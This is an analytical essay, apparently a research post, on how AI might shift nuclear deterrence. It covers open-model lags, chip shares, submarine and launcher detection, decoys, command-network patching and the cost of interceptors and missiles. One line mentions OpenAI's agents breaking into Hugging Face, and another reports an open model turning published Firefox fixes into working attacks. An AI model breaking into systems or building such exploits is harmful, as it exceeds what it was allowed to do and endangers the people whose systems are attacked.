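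Other measurements are less encouraging for a state that relies on open models. By October, open models lagged by 6 to 7 months in cyber capability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3, a better open model, and found that it also trailed by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

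China is in a stronger position than Russia because its companies make many of the leading open models. According to Epoch AI, China's best models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. These comparisons mostly involve models that developers have released or announced. A government that gets its own companies' models before release would have a longer lead.

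Pimpale expects Russia to be several years behind by the mid-2030s, because he thinks its armed forces would consider another country's AI too risky to depend on and would use only old open models. The measured lag doesn't support a delay of years in obtaining a model, though Russia might well take years to adopt one. Open models also reduce the risk he describes. A ministry can run one on a network with no outside connection, and nobody can switch it off the way Anthropic switched off its new models in June, when the US government restricted foreign access. But the ministry can't count on anyone publishing the next open model.

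### The same model with fewer chips

A state that downloads a good model still needs chips to run it. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. China's share is larger when measured by where the big computing clusters are located. Epoch AI found that, as of May 2025, China had 15 percent of these clusters' performance and the United States had about three-quarters.

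Chinese companies have kept close to the best models with less computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Z.ai still went on to produce a model only 4 to 7 months behind on AISI's tests. A company that is behind in AI can learn from published research and the leader's products, but a country that is behind in submarine detection can't download the leader's sonar data, so it would have to do much more of the work itself.

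Pruet and colleagues ask whether a nation with ten times its adversary's AI computing power could make scientific discoveries decisively faster, and leave the question open. The formula used earlier for undersea sensing gives a rough answer. Suppose both states have the same model and laboratories, but one can run ten times as many AI researchers. That state's research would go about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten) if labour and experiments count equally, but only about 1.6 times as fast if experiments count for four-fifths.

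A research project that took the attacker 2 years would then take the defender between 3.2 and 6.3 years, so a lag of a few months in models could become a lag of one to four years in the research they produce. This calculation assumes that AI does nearly all the research and that both states devote the same share of their computing power to weapons. A government that took the threat seriously could devote a much larger share. China would need to devote five times the American share to make up for its smaller computing clusters, which is possible if the United States is using most of its chips for business.

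Smaller jobs need far less computing power. AISI estimated that one long attack on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. A defence ministry could run ten thousand such attacks against copies of its own networks for less than half the price of the $1 million missile in Pimpale's example. The shortage of chips is therefore a serious handicap when inventing a new sensor but a minor one when checking existing software for flaws.

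### What the defender would have to produce

Even with equal AI, the defender's answer might take much longer than the improvement it is answering.

| Attacker's task | Answer in software or orders | Cheap hardware | Major programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Less predictable patrols | Acoustic decoys | Quieter submarines |
| Track mobile launchers | Routes timed to avoid satellites | Nets and dummy launchers | New launchers and large tunnel networks |
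| Break into NC3 | Finding and patching flaws | Backup radios and cables | Replacing old command systems |

Submarines are the defender's worst case. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy described how AI might combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar to find them. An attacker that already had the sensors could improve such a system by updating its software, but a software update can't make a submarine quieter. The Soviet navy didn't start to match the quietness of American submarines until the mid-1980s, and today's shipyards are not obviously faster.

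However, the attacker needs a major programme too if its existing sensors aren't good enough. Pimpale thinks satellites could reveal a submarine's position only temporarily, so the attacker would need underwater drones to keep following it. Winter-Levy said covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of these drones, most of which can't operate for long. Russia and China could also use their own underwater sensors to protect their submarines, which generally stay close to home.

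Winter-Levy cited a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least the next 20 years. That forecast is reassuring if sensors and countermeasures improve at their usual pace. If AI made sensing advance ten times as fast, as Pruet and colleagues suppose, sensors would make 20 years of progress in two, before shipyards could finish their next submarine.

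**Mobile launchers** are easier to protect, because most of the countermeasures are cheap hardware. AI helps the attacker mainly by shortening the time between seeing a launcher and hitting it. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour across open country, and a warhead arrives an hour after the last sighting. The launcher could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI cuts the hour to 20 minutes, the area shrinks to one-ninth, or about 560 square kilometres.

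Winter-Levy suggested making launchers drive faster. To restore the original area, this launcher would have to drive three times as fast, at 120 kilometres an hour, which is unrealistic for a heavy truck carrying a nuclear missile. Eight dummy launchers for each real one would have the same effect, since the attacker would have nine small areas to hit instead of one. Dummies are a much better answer than speed, provided the attacker can't tell them from real launchers.

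Decoy launchers on the road don't help if the real ones are in garrison. Pimpale points out that Russia and China normally keep their launchers there, where an attacker wouldn't have to search for them. Sending more of them out on patrol requires an order and a budget for fuel and crews, but no new technology.

### Geist's argument that AI favours deception

*Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), by RAND researcher Edward Geist, makes the fullest case for dummies and other tricks. Geist argues that AI could thicken the fog of war, contrary to the common assumption that it will make battlefields more transparent. A state could use AI to work out what an enemy's sensors and analysts expect to see, then feed them misleading evidence. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani cited Geist's view that AI-assisted deception could offset the attacker's improvements in surveillance.

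A defending navy might use AI to design a recording that an enemy's software would mistake for a particular submarine. An army might use it to plan the movements of dummy launchers so that they looked like a normal patrol from above. The attacker would then have to doubt whether each target it had found was real.

The argument assumes that the defender knows roughly what the attacker's sensors measure, since a dummy that looks right in a photograph may look wrong on radar. It also assumes that false signals take fewer resources to produce than to expose, and that the attacker has no separate way to check, such as a spy at the garrison. The last assumption seems the weakest, because an attacker that watched a launcher continuously from the moment it left its garage could ignore any dummies the launcher later passed.

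Deception can also help the attacker. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise an orbital bombardment system as a constellation of data centres in space, so that the defender wouldn't start its reaction cycle. Pruet and colleagues describe a related danger called "traps", which are moves that look attractive at first but turn out badly several decisions later. A state whose AI plans further ahead than its rival's could set traps that the rival couldn't see. For instance, it might let the rival discover a fake sensor programme and spend years preparing for it.

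Pimpale's main objection to countermeasures is that the attacker could counter them faster than the defender could produce new ones. As an invented example, suppose the defender takes 12 months to field a new kind of dummy and the attacker takes 3 months to learn to recognise it. Each new design would then protect the launchers for only 3 months in every 12.

The defender could avoid some of this by keeping several decoy designs hidden until a crisis. Armed forces already reserve some radar and radio settings for wartime so that enemies can't study them in advance. An attacker can't train its software on a decoy it has never seen, and it would have to plan its strike without knowing how many designs remained in storage. This makes Geist's argument fairly convincing for launchers, where a state could store decoys cheaply and bring them out within hours. It is less convincing for submarines,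 because a decoy must be in the right place at the right time to hide a noisy submarine.

He also thinks some of the attacker's problems may be computationally intractable, meaning the calculation required grows too fast for any realistic computer. Winter-Levy mentioned this argument but wasn't sure he would go that far. An attacker might not need an exact solution if an approximate one shrank the area it had to bomb.

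### Finding and patching flaws in command networks

The American NC3 network consists of more than 150 systems, according to Lalwani, so an attacker has many places to look for a flaw. The attacker might not have to disable all of them. Winter-Levy said a cyberattack could help just by delaying a response while other forces hunted for submarines and launchers.

Defenders can start with their own software, which AI can search for flaws day and night, whereas attackers have to work from an imperfect copy or risk getting caught on the real network. Open models are already useful for defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But a critic quoted in the article said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

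A nuclear command network is more like the hospital. Officials have to certify changes to it, and a patch that blocked a real launch order could be as bad as the flaw it fixed. Slow patching has become more dangerous because AI can turn published repairs into attacks. Firefox's developers publish repairs to the browser's code before users receive the update. In an October experiment by Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 turned some of those repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

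Governments don't publish repairs to their launch systems, so the result doesn't apply to secret software written for those systems. It would apply to ordinary commercial software in the same network, including on the maintenance staff's office computers. With commercial software, AI found the flaw for the attacker as soon as the supplier published a repair, while the defender still had to install it.

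Some protection doesn't depend on software. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. A hacker can't alter a letter in a safe, but the letter doesn't keep the submarine from being found.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, extra investment by both sides favoured the attacker at first and the defender later.

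For example, if a few soldiers guard a long border against an invasion, adding troops on both sides lets the invader send a stronger force through the gaps. The gaps disappear once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a network has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defender immediately patches every flaw it finds.

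| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 |
| 50 percent | 25 |
| 90 percent | 9 |
| 99 percent | 1 |

AI could move both sides down this table by helping each find a larger share of the flaws. In the short run that would hurt the defender, whose position gets worse until each side finds half of them. A defender in a nuclear contest would also need to get far past that halfway point, because even if each side found 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker would still have about a 63 percent chance of knowing at least one that the defender had missed.

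If the defender's AI lags behind the attacker's, the improvement is delayed further. If the attacker finds 99 percent of the flaws and the defender only 90 percent, about 10 percent are known only to the attacker. But two similar models would probably find many of the same flaws, so the defender would patch more of what the attacker knew. For this reason, an open model a few months behind the best could be quite useful to the defender.

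Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled only two kinds of conflict, and hunting for submarines might work the other way, with growing investment eventually favouring the attacker. A few sensors in an ocean would leave submarines plenty of room to hide. But if the attacker could cover every patrol area, making the submarines even quieter might help the defender very little.

### The price of missiles and interceptors

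In Pimpale's example of the cost-exchange ratio, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, so the state planning a disarming strike has to spend $10 on interceptors for every dollar its rival spends on missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price didn't change, that state would have to spend 10 cents for every dollar its rival spends.

That is a hundredfold cut, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could reduce the cost of military hardware tenfold. The table shows how much the result depends on the size of the saving and on who gets it.

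| Saving from AI | Interceptor | Missile | Cost of cancelling $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
| Hundredfold for the attacker, as in the example | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| Tenfold for the attacker | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| Threefold for the attacker | $3.3 million | $1 million | $3.30 |
| Tenfold for the attacker, threefold for the defender | $1 million | $333,000 | $3 |
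| Tenfold for both | $1 million | $100,000 | $10 |

So his own forecast brings the two sides level but does not reverse the ratio. Based on the accounts of his two launch companies, the threefold saving is about the most they could achieve if AI did all their research and administration for free. With a threefold saving, missiles are still a much better buy.

The table also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Pimpale gives each of the 44 existing American interceptors a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the shots are independent, the defender has to fire four to have a 96 percent chance of stopping a missile, which multiplies the figures in the last column by four. AI might improve the interceptors, but the attacker can also put decoys alongside its warheads. Winter-Levy said decoys are often much cheaper than additional interceptors.

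Two points support Pimpale's argument. A real nuclear missile, with its warhead and silo, costs far more than $1 million, so the defender's starting position is worse than his example suggests. A rich attacker also doesn't need a favourable cost ratio. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, so the United States could in principle afford to spend $10 for each Russian dollar. Excluding launch, the 100,000 orbital interceptors he has in mind would cost $1 trillion at the old price and $100 billion at a tenth of it. A superpower could plausibly spend $100 billion over several years, even if the ratio were only one to one.

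His assumption that the defender's costs stay fixed is harder to justify. The savings in his forecast come from AI that does ordinary engineering and office work, and a model some months behind the best could presumably do much of that too. It might also be cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

Pimpale's longer article also describes a world in which both the United States and China have put AI agents into their defence industries as far as they can. China's missiles would then get cheaper too, so the last two rows of the table would be a better description of an American attempt to disarm China than his example. It is more plausible that Russia's costs would stay the same, since Russia might lack both the chips and the organisation to use AI well, and its factories are already busy with the war in Ukraine.

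Cheaper hardware doesn't necessarily arrive sooner. AI could halve the price of a missile by handling the paperwork, but the factory could still wait two years for a rocket motor. How long the defender stays vulnerable depends more on how long its weapons take to build than on what they cost.

### Speeding up both sides

Suppose AI cuts the attacker's buildup from 6 years to 2. The defender has already used AI to speed up its paperwork tenfold, so its response cycle takes 6.2 years. It spends 2.2 years noticing the threat, deciding how to respond and finding the money, and 4 years building what it needs to respond.

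| Effect of AI on the defender's building | Answer arrives after | Window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 years | 4.2 years |
| Three times as fast | About 3.5 years | About 1.5 years |
| Instant | 2.2 years | About 10 weeks |

If both sides can build faster by the same factor, the window shrinks by almost two-thirds. Whether the defender can match the attacker's speedup depends mainly on what it is building. Production of dummy launchers might speed up nearly as much, because a factory could make many of them at once from ordinary parts. Production of a quieter submarine probably wouldn't, since it would still have to wait for a shipyard and sea trials.

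The defender's lag in AI models hardly matters in this example. Even if it was always seven months behind, the defender would start building 2.2 years after the buildup began, with better AI than the attacker had at the start. A shortage of chips might matter more, because it could reduce the speedup from AI. If building went only twice as fast, the defender's response would be ready 4.2 years after the buildup began, and the window would last 2.2 years.

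If AI sped up everything on both sides threefold, the original 8-year cycle would take about 2.7 years and the 2-year window would shrink to 8 months. If the defender built three times as fast but didn't speed up as much at noticing the threat, deciding and finding the money, the window would be about 1.5 years. Those early stages take longer than the attacker's entire buildup, so even instant building would leave a gap. To respond on time while building three times as fast, the defender would have to finish the early stages in 8 months.
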